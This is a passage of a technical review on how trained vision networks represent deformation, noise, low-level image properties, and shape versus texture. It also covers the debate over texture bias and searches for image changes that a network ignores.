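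The filters are consistent with this. In VGG-11 trained on CIFAR-10, low spatial frequencies came to dominate the filters in layers 2 to 6, so their neighbouring weights became more alike. This did not happen in layers 1, 7 and 8, and the gaps between the rewired and original networks appeared mainly at these three layers. On ImageNet, the filters became smoother in every layer except the first.

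### Detecting the distance between two pixels

Photographs vary in so many ways that it is hard to calculate how spatial pooling should affect $D$ and $G$. Tomasini and colleagues therefore designed scale-detection tasks, in which every picture is blank except for two bright pixels. In one version, the network classifies pictures by whether the distance between the pixels is below a threshold, and in another by whether both pixels are in the same block of a fixed grid.

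Spatial pooling solves the second version easily. Take a row of eight pixels divided into two blocks of four, and let each layer add up neighbouring pairs:

| | Pixels in the same block | Pixels in different blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 1 0 1 0 0 0 0 | 0 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 |
| Layer 1 | 1 1 0 0 | 1 0 1 0 |
| Layer 2 | 2 0 | 1 1 |

A 2 in the second layer shows that both bright pixels are in one block, and their positions within the block no longer matter.

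The trained networks did something very similar. In a one-dimensional version of the distance task, training changed the average first-layer filter from 0.013, 0.002, −0.007 to 0.293, 0.261, 0.293. When Tomasini and colleagues trained standard networks on the two-dimensional task, rewiring the channels made almost no difference, so the networks relied on spatial pooling alone.

In a layer whose units each add up a patch of $A$ pixels, $D$ is proportional to $1/A$, because moving a bright pixel by one place changes the layer's output only if the pixel crosses into the next patch. One pixel in two can cross when the patches are two pixels wide, and one in four when they are four pixels wide.

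### How the same operation raises sensitivity to noise

Rectification makes averaging less effective at reducing noise, because it removes the negative values before most of the adding takes place, leaving nothing to cancel the positive ones. On a blank background, noise with a standard deviation of 1 has an average value of about 0.4 after rectification. Its sum over $A$ pixels therefore grows in proportion to $A$, and is about 26 for 64 pixels and 102 for 256. Without rectification, positive and negative values would partly cancel, and the sum would have a typical size of $\sqrt{A}$, or 8 for 64 pixels and 16 for 256.

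To get the squared distance for a whole layer, square the typical sum and multiply by the number of units, which is proportional to $1/A$ when the patches don't overlap. With rectification this gives $A^2/A = A$, and without it $A/A = 1$. The total from the two bright pixels stays the same size from layer to layer, so

$$D \propto \frac{1}{A},\qquad G \propto A,\qquad R \propto \frac{1}{A^2}.$$

When the filters move one position at a time, as in the table of averaged rows, $D$ falls faster, in proportion to $1/A^2$, where $A$ is the width of the effective receptive field, and $R$ falls in proportion to $1/A^3$. Measurements on trained one-dimensional networks matched these predictions through most of the layers. Before training, $D$ and $G$ didn't change with depth, even though the theoretical receptive fields were just as wide.

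Tomasini and colleagues tested the explanation by replacing rectification with tanh, which treats positive and negative values symmetrically. $G$ then stayed almost constant through much of the network, while $D$ fell in the early layers much as before. Rectification therefore caused most of the rise in noise sensitivity in this task.

The mechanism may be weaker for photographs, which rarely have blank backgrounds. The researchers tried tanh only on the artificial task. Petrini and colleagues offer another explanation for why accurate networks are sensitive to noise, and both explanations could be correct. A classifier's output has to change sharply at the boundary between two categories. A network that ignores deformation can learn where these sharp changes belong from fewer examples, but the sharp changes also make it respond more to noise.

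### Why networks that ignore deformation are more accurate

*How Deep Networks Learn Sparse and Hierarchical Data* (Tomasini and Wyart, 2024) explains the link between deformation and accuracy with another artificial dataset. Each category produces a few large features, each of those produces smaller ones, and so on down to the pixels. Every feature has several interchangeable versions, called synonyms, just as a dog can have pointed or floppy ears. Blank spaces separate the features, which can therefore move slightly without changing the category.

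The researchers replaced features with synonyms, or shifted features without replacing them, and measured how far a layer's activations moved. Sensitivity to both changes fell at about the training-set size at which the network learned to classify. This held for several convolutional designs and even for fully connected networks.

Their explanation is that all the synonyms and shifted versions of a feature predict the category equally well, so training groups them together once there are enough examples to detect this. The network then learns what a feature means and learns to ignore its exact position through the same process, which would explain why the better networks are relatively insensitive to deformation.

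The number of examples that the convolutional networks needed was roughly proportional to

$$(s_0+1)^2\,n_c\,m^L,$$

where $s_0$ is the number of blank spaces per feature, $n_c$ the number of categories, $m$ the number of synonyms and $L$ the number of levels. With ten categories, ten synonyms and two levels, $n_c m^L$ is 1,000, and two blank spaces per feature multiply this by nine.

The model also predicts that, after enough training, the second layer is insensitive to changes in the smallest features, the third layer is also insensitive to changes one level up, and so on through the deeper layers. Tomasini and Wyart confirmed this only for artificial data because they had no way to swap synonyms in photographs.

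### Information about brightness, contrast and edges

Deformation tests measure what happens when features move, but training also changes how strongly units respond to low-level properties such as luminosity and contrast. In *Prune and distill*, Muratore, Tafazoli and colleagues (2022) compared VGG-16 before and after training on ImageNet. They sampled 250 units from each layer and recorded their activations for 1,500 photographs. For each unit, they also calculated properties of the part of the photograph inside its receptive field, including luminosity (the average pixel value) and contrast (the average strength of the changes in brightness).

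They then used mutual information to measure how much each activation $Y$ reduces uncertainty about each property $X$. After sorting the values of both into 20 bins, the formula is

$$I(X;Y)=H(X)-H(X\mid Y).$$

Here $H(X)=-\sum_x p(x)\log p(x)$ is the entropy of the property, which measures how uncertain it is, and $H(X\mid Y)$ is the average entropy that remains once the activation is known.

Some properties are more uncertain than others to begin with, so Muratore and colleagues divided by $H(X)$. The score for a layer is the average over its units:

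$$U=\left\langle\frac{I(X;Y)}{H(X)}\right\rangle_{\text{units}}.$$

Suppose half the patches are dark and half are bright, so $H(X)$ is 1 bit. A unit that is active for every bright patch and no dark ones scores 1. A unit that is active for three quarters of the bright patches and one quarter of the dark ones scores 0.19.

| Property | Trained network | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Luminosity | Much lower from the first layer, then falls with depth | Starts high and falls gradually |
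| Contrast | Peaks in the third convolution, then drops below the untrained network | No such rise and fall |
| Direction of the main edge | Peaks in the fifth convolution, then drops below the untrained network | No such peak |
| Directions of the two main edges (a corner) | Peaks in the fifth convolution, then falls more slowly | No such peak |
| Category | Low for half the network, then rises, most sharply in the fully connected layers | No trend |

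The sudden loss of luminosity occurs because the weights in a trained first-layer filter tend to sum to zero, as in −1, 0, 1. Such a filter outputs 0 for any uniform patch, however bright. The weights of a small random filter often don't sum to zero, so its output depends on brightness.

The results for contrast and edges add to the claim that shallow layers respond to low-level properties by showing that training first makes units more informative about these properties and then less so. Muratore and colleagues point out that Tafazoli and colleagues found similar losses of luminosity and contrast information along the rat visual cortex in 2017.

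To test whether the losses require training, Muratore and colleagues built hybrid networks with trained weights up to a certain layer and random weights after it. Information about contrast rose through the random convolutions, so its loss in the fully trained network was due to training. Information about edge direction dropped sharply after the fifth convolution even when all the later layers were random, though not as far as in the fully trained network. This suggests that part of the loss of edge information comes from the network's structure, and they mention growing receptive fields as a likely reason.

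The scores describe single units, so they could miss information that a layer spreads over many units. The properties also change meaning with depth, because they describe a patch 3 pixels wide in the first layer and a much larger area in later ones. Comparing trained and untrained networks avoids this second problem, because the comparison uses the same patches. Muratore and colleagues note that skip connections and attention make receptive fields harder to define, so they did not extend the method to ResNets or vision transformers.

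### Other designs and other tasks

In *SEIS*, Lin, Farrahi and Cai (2026) compared convolutional networks with a vision transformer. They slightly rotated, shifted and rescaled each picture and calculated two scores for every layer. The equivariance score is high if a linear transformation can convert the spatial patterns in the original picture's activations into those for the changed picture. The invariance score is high only if the patterns also stay in the same places. A layer that accurately tracks a moving object therefore has high equivariance and low invariance.

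| Network | Equivariance, early to late | Invariance |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 0.94 → 0.51 | Low in the middle, 0.14 at the end |
| ViT-B/16 (vision transformer) | 0.44 → 0.59 → 0.47 | 0.03 to 0.06 throughout |
| Mixer-B/16 (mixes patches without convolution or attention) | 0.36 → about 0.60 | 0.03 → 0.12 → 0.09 |

In the convolutional networks, late layers kept less spatial structure and became somewhat more invariant, but the transformer showed no such change. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025), which searches for image changes that a chosen unit ignores, also found little difference between searches based on a transformer's middle and deep layers.

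The transformer's answers may still be stable, since Lin and colleagues excluded the class token, from which the transformer produces its answer. In *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022) measured how much the outputs of hundreds of trained networks changed under extremely small shifts. Transformers were often more stable than convolutional networks, and more accurate networks tended to be more stable whatever their design.

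Gruver and colleagues also traced much of the instability in convolutional networks to rectification and to layers that shrink the grid. Shrinking can turn a small shift into a large change. If a layer keeps every second number of the row 1 0 1 0 1 0, it gets 1 1 1, but after a one-pixel shift it gets 0 0 0. This is called aliasing, and because of it, reducing resolution doesn't always make a network less sensitive to position.

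Lin and colleagues found that the training task also matters, though not quite as the third explanation predicts. They trained the same ResNet-50 to classify pictures, to label every pixel with a category, or to do both. In the deepest shared layer, the network trained on both tasks had the highest invariance and equivariance, and the one trained only to classify had the lowest. They attribute this to the classifier's final step, which averages over all positions. If that step removes information about position, earlier layers don't need to remove as much of it.

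Training a ResNet-18 on slightly rotated, shifted and rescaled pictures raised its deepest layer's invariance score from about 0.28 to 0.41 and its equivariance score from about 0.45 to 0.62. A layer can therefore become more tolerant of a change in the image while keeping more information about that change.

### Which causes the evidence separates

There is strong evidence against built-in pooling as the main cause. Ruderman and colleagues added and removed pooling layers while keeping the rest of the network similar, and the trained networks ended up nearly the same. Growing receptive fields can't explain the fall in $R$ on their own, since $R$ was about 1 at every depth in untrained networks. Growing receptive fields may still explain part of the loss of information about edge direction.

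Training is harder to separate from receptive fields. Training produces the smooth filters that are insensitive to small movements, but in the scale-detection tasks their effect depends directly on how wide an area each unit covers. The fully connected network also shows that training may not lower $R$ without a suitable design or much more data.

It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from training to classify. The experiments on $R$ used only classifiers, so comparing them with untrained networks can't distinguish the effect of this task from that of training in general. The random-label experiment and the persistence of low-level grouping in DINOv2 and iGPT suggest that the task matters, but neither result includes a measurement of $R$. A direct test would train one network design on several tasks with the same pictures, then measure $D$ and $G$ in every layer.

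## What a layer encodes about shape and texture, and what the classifier uses

A smooth deformation moves contours slightly but leaves an object's shape and texture recognisable. Stronger changes can separate the two, for example by filling the outline of a knife with elephant skin. Researchers have used such changes to test whether networks recognise objects by shape or by texture, and their conclusions conflict. One reason is that some experiments measure what a layer encodes, while others record only which category the network chooses. Another is that "shape" can mean anything from an object's whole outline to short pieces of contour.

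### Estimating each layer's share of shape and texture

Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Shape or Texture*, estimated how much of each layer represents shape and how much texture. They used a style-transfer program, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to give every photograph five new textures. From the results they formed shape pairs, which are the same photograph with two different textures, and texture pairs, which are two photographs of different kinds of object with the same texture.

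If a unit responds to texture, its activations for the two pictures in a texture pair should rise and fall together. Over many pairs, with activations $z_i^a$ and $z_i^b$ for unit $i$, the correlation is

$$\rho_i = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(z_i^a, z_i^b)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(z_i^a)\operatorname{Var}(z_i^b)}}.$$

Suppose there are only two textures, and a unit outputs 5 for stripes and 1 for dots, whatever the object. Texture pairs, which share a texture, give 5 and 5 or 1 and 1, so their correlation is 1. Shape pairs, which share a shape but differ in texture, always give one 5 and one 1, so their correlation is −1. With five textures, the shape-pair correlation would be −0.25.

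The last step converts the correlations into shares of the layer. If $\bar\rho_s$ and $\bar\rho_t$ are the average correlations for shape pairs and texture pairs, then

$$\text{shape share} = \frac{e^{\bar\rho_s}}{e^{\bar\rho_s}+e^{\bar\rho_t}+e^{1}}.$$

The numerator of the texture share is $e^{\bar\rho_t}$, and the rest of the layer counts as "residual". Islam and colleagues describe the scores as sums over units, but their percentages imply averages, because sums would make nearly the whole layer residual.

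The table gives their results for an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. The last two columns are the average correlations that the shares imply.

| Layer | Shape share | Texture share | Implied $\bar\rho_s$ | Implied $\bar\rho_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 17.0% | 35.0% | −0.04 | 0.68 |
| Second convolution | 20.7% | 27.2% | 0.08 | 0.35 |
| Fifth convolution | 21.3% | 24.5% | 0.07 | 0.21 |
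| Last pooling step | 21.7% | 23.8% | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| fc6 | 18.8% | 28.7% | −0.03 | 0.40 |
| fc7 | 18.0% | 30.6% | −0.05 | 0.48 |

Texture had a larger share than shape in every layer. Its share fell through the convolutional layers and rose again in the fully connected ones.

These shares are more useful for comparing layers or networks than as absolute amounts, because they are not literal fractions of the units. A layer with zero correlation for both kinds of pair would still get 21% for shape and 21% for texture. The implied correlation for shape stayed near zero throughout, and most of the change came from texture. The method also gave 13% to shape in BagNet-9, whose units have receptive fields only 9 pixels wide, too narrow for the outline of most objects.

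Training can change these shares substantially. AlexNet was trained on Stylized ImageNet, a version of ImageNet in which style transfer has replaced the original textures. The shares in the first convolution barely changed (16.6% shape and 35.3% texture), but at fc7 shape had the larger share, 26.0% against 21.5% for texture.

### Recovering silhouettes from each stage

In a second experiment, Islam and colleagues tested whether a small readout could recover an object's silhouette from ResNet-50's activations. They froze the network and trained one convolutional layer to mark which pixels belonged to an object. They trained a separate readout to predict each pixel's category as well. The score is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap, divided by the area they cover together, averaged over the categories.

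| Stage of ResNet-50 | Shape share | Texture share | Silhouette score | Category score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 42.2% | 44.7% | 4.6% |
| 2 | 14.1% | 40.2% | 52.7% | 6.4% |
| 3 | 14.6% | 39.5% | 59.6% | 10.9% |
| 4 | 15.3% | 37.9% | 70.8% | 33.9% |
| 5 | 17.0% | 33.8% | 70.6% | 50.9% |

The silhouette score stopped improving at stage 4, but the category score kept rising. An object's outline can therefore be easier to read out from a layer than its category. Combining stages 2 to 5 raised the silhouette score to 77.3%, so the earlier stages held some outline information that the readout couldn't get from stage 5 alone.

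The stage 1 result is weak evidence that the network learned to encode shape, because the same kind of readout scored 48.0% on the last stage of an untrained ResNet-50. Later stages also have more channels and larger receptive fields, which make an outline easier to detect with any readout.

### Pictures in which shape and texture conflict

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2019) tested whether shape or texture determines a classifier's answer. They made pictures in which the two pointed to different categories, such as a knife with the texture of an elephant. To make them, they used style transfer based on Gram matrices, which record a layer's texture statistics but not position. People usually classified the pictures by shape, while convolutional networks trained on ImageNet usually classified them by texture.

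This was a surprise because many researchers had assumed that networks build up from edges to whole object shapes. The experiment became the standard test of shape and texture preference. As Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, describe it, the test has 1,280 pictures in 16 categories, made from 160 shape sources and 48 texture sources. The usual score is

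$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_s}{n_s+n_t},$$

where $n_s$ and $n_t$ are the numbers of answers that match the shape and the texture. It ignores answers that match neither. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested a ResNet-50 that chose the shape category for 11.7% of the pictures and the texture category for 48.4%. Its shape bias was therefore 11.7/60.1 = 19.5%, but for about 40% of the pictures it chose neither category.

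Hermann and colleagues traced much of the preference for texture to how the networks were trained. Researchers commonly train on random crops, some covering as little as 8% of the photograph. A small crop may cut off most of an animal's outline but keep its fur, so texture becomes the more reliable clue. Training on central crops instead raised ResNet-50's shape bias to 28.4%.

Larger changes to training had a larger effect. With colour distortion, blur, noise, less extreme crops and longer training, the same network design reached a shape bias of 62.2%. This preference for shape came with lower accuracy on ordinary photographs, which fell from 76.6% to 71.1% on ImageNet.

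### Shape in layers of networks that choose texture

A network that classifies images by texture may still encode shape. Hermann and colleagues trained readouts on frozen ImageNet networks to identify the shape or the texture category of conflict pictures. In AlexNet's convolutional layers, the readouts identified shape with 77.9% accuracy and texture with 65.6%. Just before ResNet-50's final pooling step, accuracy was 66.2% for shape and 80.9% for texture. Shape became harder to recover in the last layers of both networks.

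In AlexNet's convolutional layers, shape was easier to decode than texture, although Islam and colleagues estimated that texture had the larger share in every layer. The full network's answers matched the shape in only 16.4% of the conflict pictures and the texture in 41.8%. The classifier therefore made little use of shape information that a simple readout could recover.

Training on one property can also make others less decodable. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on artificial pictures whose shape, texture and colour varied independently. When a network was trained to classify one property, that property became easier to decode than before training, unless it was already perfectly decodable. The other two became harder to decode, but decoding accuracy for them stayed above chance.

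They also trained networks on pictures in which two properties predicted the label equally well. Colour then became more decodable than shape, and shape more decodable than texture. When shape and texture both predicted the label perfectly, texture was less decodable from AlexNet's last pooling layer than from the same layer of the untrained network. This is evidence against a general preference for texture in convolutional networks, though it comes from decoding layers and not from how the networks classified pictures with conflicting shape and texture.

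### Suppressing one property at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, made three objections to the conflict pictures:

- Style transfer copies more than texture. A picture with a "chair" texture can also contain the colours of chairs and pieces of their contours.
- The texture covers the background as well as the object, so a network that combines evidence from every position gets more evidence for texture than for shape.
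- People answered by clicking icons that showed each category's silhouette, which may have encouraged them to choose by shape.

They also argued that preferring a property is different from relying on it. A network might follow texture when it conflicts with shape, but still recognise ordinary photographs nearly as well when texture is suppressed. To measure reliance, they suppressed one property at a time and calculated the share of the original accuracy that remained.

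To suppress shape, they cut each picture into a grid of square patches and shuffled them. Shuffling a 3 × 3 grid, with patches about 75 pixels wide, keeps large parts of an object intact but destroys their overall arrangement. They called this global shape suppression. Shuffling a 6 × 6 grid, with patches about 37 pixels wide, also breaks up the parts, which they called local shape suppression. To suppress texture, they used a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges by averaging each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour. To suppress colour, they converted the picture to grey.

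Burgert and colleagues checked the shape and texture transformations on 800 ImageNet pictures, using measures for which a value of 1 means no loss. They measured texture by the variation in brightness within small windows and by the energy at high spatial frequencies. They measured shape by comparing edge maps and by correlating the changes in brightness at each position.

| Transformation | Local variance | High-frequency energy | Edge similarity | Gradient correlation |
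|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral filter | 0.548 | 0.493 | 0.737 | 0.855 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.392 | 0.306 | 0.744 | 0.579 |
| Patch shuffle, 6 × 6 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.205 | 0.147 |
| Patch rotation, 6 × 6 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.339 | 0.247 |

The main experiment used the bilateral filter because it preserved shape better than ordinary blur did. The perfect texture scores for shuffling are partly a result of the formula, which caps both measures at 1. Shuffling creates sharp seams between patches, and the cap hides any texture energy that the seams add. Shuffling was also the stronger manipulation, leaving a fifth or less of the measured shape, while the filter left about half of the measured texture.

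### What networks and people keep

The main experiment used 50 pictures from each of 16 categories. Twenty people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose from a grid of category names instead of icons. The table shows the share of their original accuracy that people and some of the 12 networks kept.

| | Global shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed | Texture suppressed | Colour suppressed |
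|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| ViT | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP ViT | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues concluded that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape. Suppressing local shape lowered accuracy more than suppressing texture did for 88% of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. The exceptions included corn, zebras and stone walls, which have distinctive repeating patterns.

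The standard ResNet50 kept slightly less accuracy without texture than without global shape, so its results don't show that an object's overall arrangement matters more than texture. The case for shape depends on the 6 × 6 shuffle, which also disrupts the overall arrangement. But the network kept 83% of its accuracy after the 3 × 3 shuffle, so most of the further loss after the 6 × 6 shuffle probably came from breaking up smaller parts.

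Some of the loss came from the seams. To test this, Burgert and colleagues copied the seams from a shuffled picture onto the original without moving any patches. With an 8 × 8 grid, the standard ResNet50 scored 54% with the seams alone and 7% with full shuffling. ConvNeXtV2 scored 91% and 35%. Moving the patches therefore had a large effect of its own, but the seams make the standard ResNet50 look more dependent on local shape than it is. The scoring rule had a similar effect. The main results counted an answer only if its probability exceeded 0.5. When the researchers accepted the most probable category instead, the network's score rose from 28% to 36%.

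The two ResNet50s have the same design, so the rise from 28% to 62% must come from training. But modern training doesn't always help, since EfficientNet and MobileNetV3 kept less than a quarter of their accuracy when local shape was suppressed. The kind of image matters too, since networks trained on satellite and aerial photographs relied more on texture, and many trained on medical images relied heavily on colour.

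### Comparing transformations that do equal damage

Suppressing one property can lower accuracy more than suppressing another, either because the network relies more on that property or because the transformation removes more of what distinguishes the categories. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to separate these explanations by comparing shape and texture suppression at levels that make the categories equally hard to distinguish.

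They described each picture by the strength of its brightness patterns at several scales in 21 regions, without using a neural network. They then found the combinations of these features that best separated the 16 categories. Let $J$ be the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. The damage is

$$\text{SDI} = 1-\frac{J_{\text{suppressed}}}{J_{\text{original}}}.$$

For example, if a blur reduces $J$ from 2.0 to 1.2, the damage is 0.4. Jiang and colleagues suppressed texture with Gaussian blur at many strengths. To suppress shape, they replaced patch shuffling with a smooth distortion that moves the points of a grid and leaves no seams. At similar levels of damage, all five convolutional networks kept less accuracy under blur than under distortion. This reverses the ranking that Burgert and colleagues reported.

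But the two experiments differed in their transformations as well as their comparisons. A smooth distortion leaves many short contours intact, and accurate networks are relatively insensitive to small smooth deformations. Gaussian blur weakens contours along with texture, as the gradient correlation of 0.579 shows. The networks may therefore have lost more accuracy under blur partly because blur removed local shape.

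The damage scale has limits too. Jiang and colleagues fitted it to the same 800 original pictures that they used as the baseline, and kept up to 512 features before separating the categories. With so many features for so few pictures, the scale may partly measure departures from accidental details of those pictures. It still gives us reason not to assume that a blur and a shuffle are comparable just because each changes the property it is meant to change.

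Kim and colleagues instead showed shape and texture in separate pictures. Their 6,000 images include 10 categories that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglasses, and 10 that people recognise mainly by texture, such as brain coral. They scored each network by how high the correct category ranked among all its possible answers. ResNet-50's texture preference was 0.49, almost exactly balanced, compared with 0.77 on the original conflict pictures.

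The original pictures may have favoured texture for some networks, but they were also hard to read. People agreed much less about the textures in them (an agreement score of 0.29, where 1 is perfect) than about the shapes (0.73). The new score doesn't require putting both clues in one picture. However, it compares shape and texture across different categories, so it can't show which clue a network would use for the same object.

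### Local contours and global shape

The 2026 position paper *Position: Evidence and Implications of Texture Bias in Deep Neural Networks* defends the original claim about texture. It argues that apparent evidence for shape usually reflects sensitivity to local fragments, which researchers have confused with an understanding of global shape. Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, presents the experiment behind the argument and objects to both earlier methods, because texture spreads into the background in conflict pictures and some of the suppressed property remains in suppression experiments.

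Kayyam trained small networks from scratch on pictures 28 pixels wide. Every square contained stripes and every circle contained dots, so either shape or texture was enough to give the right answer. The objects varied in size and position, and the background was plain. Kayyam then tested the networks on squares with dots, circles with stripes, shapes without texture, and textures filling the whole picture.

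All the networks were almost perfectly accurate when shape and texture agreed. When the two conflicted, accuracy scored by shape fell sharply because the networks followed texture. They also did better with texture alone than with shape alone, so the conflict and suppression tests both showed a preference for texture. Kayyam concludes that this preference comes from the design of convolutional networks, whose units respond to small regions and whose pooling steps discard spatial relationships.

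This shows that a convolutional network can rely more on texture than on shape even when the texture is confined to the object and both are equally reliable clues. It doesn't establish the cause. A fully connected network, which has no local filters or pooling, also did better with texture than with shape. Texture may have been easier to learn in this task because the outlines changed in size and position while the kind of pattern inside them did not. Hermann and Lampinen's networks, trained on different artificial pictures, represented shape more clearly than texture when both predicted the label.

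How much arrangement matters also depends on what the network has to recognise. Farahat, Effenberger and Vinck (2022), in *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks*, shuffled activations inside the network instead of patches of the picture, to avoid seams. They trained networks with receptive fields between 11 and 227 pixels wide. They then froze each one and trained a second network on the activations of its last convolutional layer, either in their original positions or shuffled.

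For line drawings, the second network greatly improved accuracy when the first had small receptive fields, and shuffling removed much of this improvement. For animal photographs and ImageNet pictures, the improvement was smaller, and shuffling eliminated it. Farahat and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks can learn how features are arranged, but only up to an intermediate scale. This fits the ResNet50 results, in which shuffling large patches had little effect but shuffling smaller ones had a large effect.

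### Where the two sides disagree

The dispute is partly about definitions. The table shows what each experiment treats as shape and whether it measures a layer or the classifier's final answer.

| Experiment | What counts as shape | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Islam and colleagues, paired pictures | Whatever survives a change of texture | Each layer |
| Islam and colleagues, silhouettes | The outline of the object | Each stage |
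| Geirhos and colleagues | Outlines and interior contours | Final answer |
| Hermann and colleagues, readouts | Outlines and interior contours | Individual layers |
| Burgert and colleagues | The arrangement of large or small patches | Final answer |
| Jiang and colleagues, accuracy tests | Structure that a smooth distortion disrupts | Final answer |
| Kim and colleagues | Outlines and distinctive parts that don't repeat | Final answer |
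| Farahat and colleagues | The arrangement of features inside a network | Final answer, after a change to one layer |
| Kayyam | The outline of a square or circle | Final answer |

Burgert and colleagues and Kayyam both conclude that standard convolutional networks depend heavily on local structure, though their titles suggest less agreement. Burgert and colleagues count pieces of contour as local shape, while Kayyam doesn't accept them as evidence that a network recognises shape. A network that identifies a cat from an ear and a patch of whiskers would fit both descriptions.

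The 6 × 6 shuffle suggests that those pieces of contour matter more than surface texture, while the comparison at equal damage suggests the reverse. Neither result settles the question, because shuffling adds seams and blur weakens contours. A better test would remove fine surface patterns while leaving every contour in place, then break the contours without adding edges. It would match the damage from the two changes using a measure fitted to other pictures.

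They also disagree about whether the network's design is the cause. Changing only the training raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 62.2%, and its accuracy under local shape suppression from 28% to 62%, so the design doesn't determine the balance between shape and texture. It may still limit how well a network can represent the arrangement of an object's parts. Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez (2024) describe an index that measures this ability at any layer without comparing shape with texture. Across 92 networks, including convolutional networks and transformers trained on various tasks, sensitivity to the arrangement of parts was low to modest, which suggests that the weakness with global shape isn't specific to convolution.

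## Searching for image changes that a network ignores

When an experimenter chooses which properties of an image to change, such as its shape, texture, position, rotation or blur, the tests can only show how a network responds to those properties. They can also miss changes that cancel out when combined. Suppose a unit's activation is the redness of a picture plus its contrast, and a photograph scores 3 for redness and 5 for contrast. Adding 2 to the redness raises the activation from 8 to 10, and subtracting 2 from the contrast lowers it from 8 to 6. An experimenter who tries the changes separately will correctly conclude that the unit is sensitive to both properties, but won't find out that making the two changes together leaves the activation at 8.

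A picture made of 150,528 numbers can be changed in too many ways to test them all. A program can search for a picture that differs as much as possible from a starting picture but activates the unit about as strongly. The unit ignores the difference between the two pictures, which may be one that nobody had thought to test.

### Stretch-and-Squeeze

Tausani, Muratore and colleagues present a search of this kind, called Stretch-and-Squeeze, in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*. It starts with a target unit, such as the one that gives the score for "cup", and a reference picture that activates it strongly. Let $u(x)$ be the target unit's activation for picture $x$, let $a(x)$ be the list of activations at some earlier stage of the network, and let $x^*$ be the reference picture. The search has two objectives:

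$$\text{stretch: maximise } \|a(x)-a(x^*)\|, \qquad \text{squeeze: minimise } |u(x)-u(x^*)|.$$

The earlier stage can be any layer, or the pixels. A successful search finds a change that strongly affects this stage but has little effect on the target unit. Reversing the objectives gives an adversarial image, which stays close to the reference at the earlier stage but produces a very different response in the target unit.

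The program uses an image generator rather than editing pixels directly. The generator is a separate network that turns a code of 4,096 numbers into a picture. In each round, the program draws 50 codes at random, generates their pictures, runs them through the tested network and ranks the results. It then adjusts the probabilities so that the next 50 codes tend to resemble the best 30%. This evolutionary search needs only the tested network's activations, not its weights, so researchers could also use it on neurons in a brain.

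Ranking is difficult with two objectives, because one picture may be better at stretching and another at squeezing. Suppose a round produces these four pictures:

| Picture | Distance from the reference | Change in the unit's activation |
|---|---|---|
| A | 250 | 3 |
| B | 200 | 1 |
| C | 180 | 2 |
| D | 260 | 9 |

B beats C on both objectives, since it is farther from the reference and changes the activation less. No picture beats A, B or D on both, so those three make up the first Pareto front. C belongs to the second front, which contains the pictures that no other picture beats once the first front is removed. Within each front, the program puts the smallest change in activation first, so the full ranking is B, A, D, C. Combining the two objectives into one score would also rank the pictures, but the experimenter would have to decide how much extra distance offsets a given change in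 activation.

The search ends after 500 rounds, or sooner if at least 90% of the pictures in a round activate the unit as strongly as the most effective of about 1.2 million ImageNet photographs. Both objectives are necessary. When the researchers maximised only the pixel distance from the reference, the unit's activation stayed far below its value for the reference. When they preserved only the activation, the resulting pictures were no farther from the reference than the random starting pictures.

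### Changes that ResNet-50 ignores

Tausani and colleagues mainly studied two versions of ResNet-50, one with standard training and one with adversarial training. In adversarial training, a program searches for small changes to each training picture that make the network misclassify it, and the network learns to classify the changed pictures correctly.

They ran 10 searches for each of 77 category units in the adversarially trained network. Stretching the pixels moved the pictures an average of 271 from the reference in Euclidean distance, equivalent to changing every colour value by 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two photographs of the same ImageNet category are about 143 apart. Stretching lowered the unit's activation by an average of 34%. The adversarial searches moved the pictures by only 72 but lowered the activation by 111%, to below zero. The most extreme shifts, rotations and rescalings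 they tried changed the pixels less than stretching did but lowered the activation much more.

The 34% fall was measured from artificial pictures that another search had designed to activate each unit as strongly as possible. Even after the fall, most activations were in the top 0.1% of those that natural photographs produce. The units therefore ignored the changes only in the sense that they still responded strongly.

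The kind of change depended on which stage the researchers stretched:

| Stretched stage | Main differences from the reference |
|---|---|
| Pixels | Luminance and contrast |
| Middle convolutional layer | Texture and colour |
| Deep convolutional layer | Pose or viewpoint, sometimes the number of objects |

These descriptions come from looking at the pictures, and the researchers note that they are approximate. For example, stretching the pixels also changed the size of objects. As a more objective check, the researchers trained a classifier to identify the stretched stage from the pictures alone. Its accuracy was nearly perfect for the standard network and more than 80% for the adversarially trained one, compared with 33% for guessing. This confirms that the three sets differ, but not that "texture" or "viewpoint" is the right name for the difference.

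If the descriptions are right, the middle layer responds to differences in texture that have little effect on the category unit, and the deep layer still responds to differences in viewpoint. This fits the results with rendered chairs and cars, in which viewpoint still accounted for some of the variation in later layers, though a smaller share than in earlier ones.

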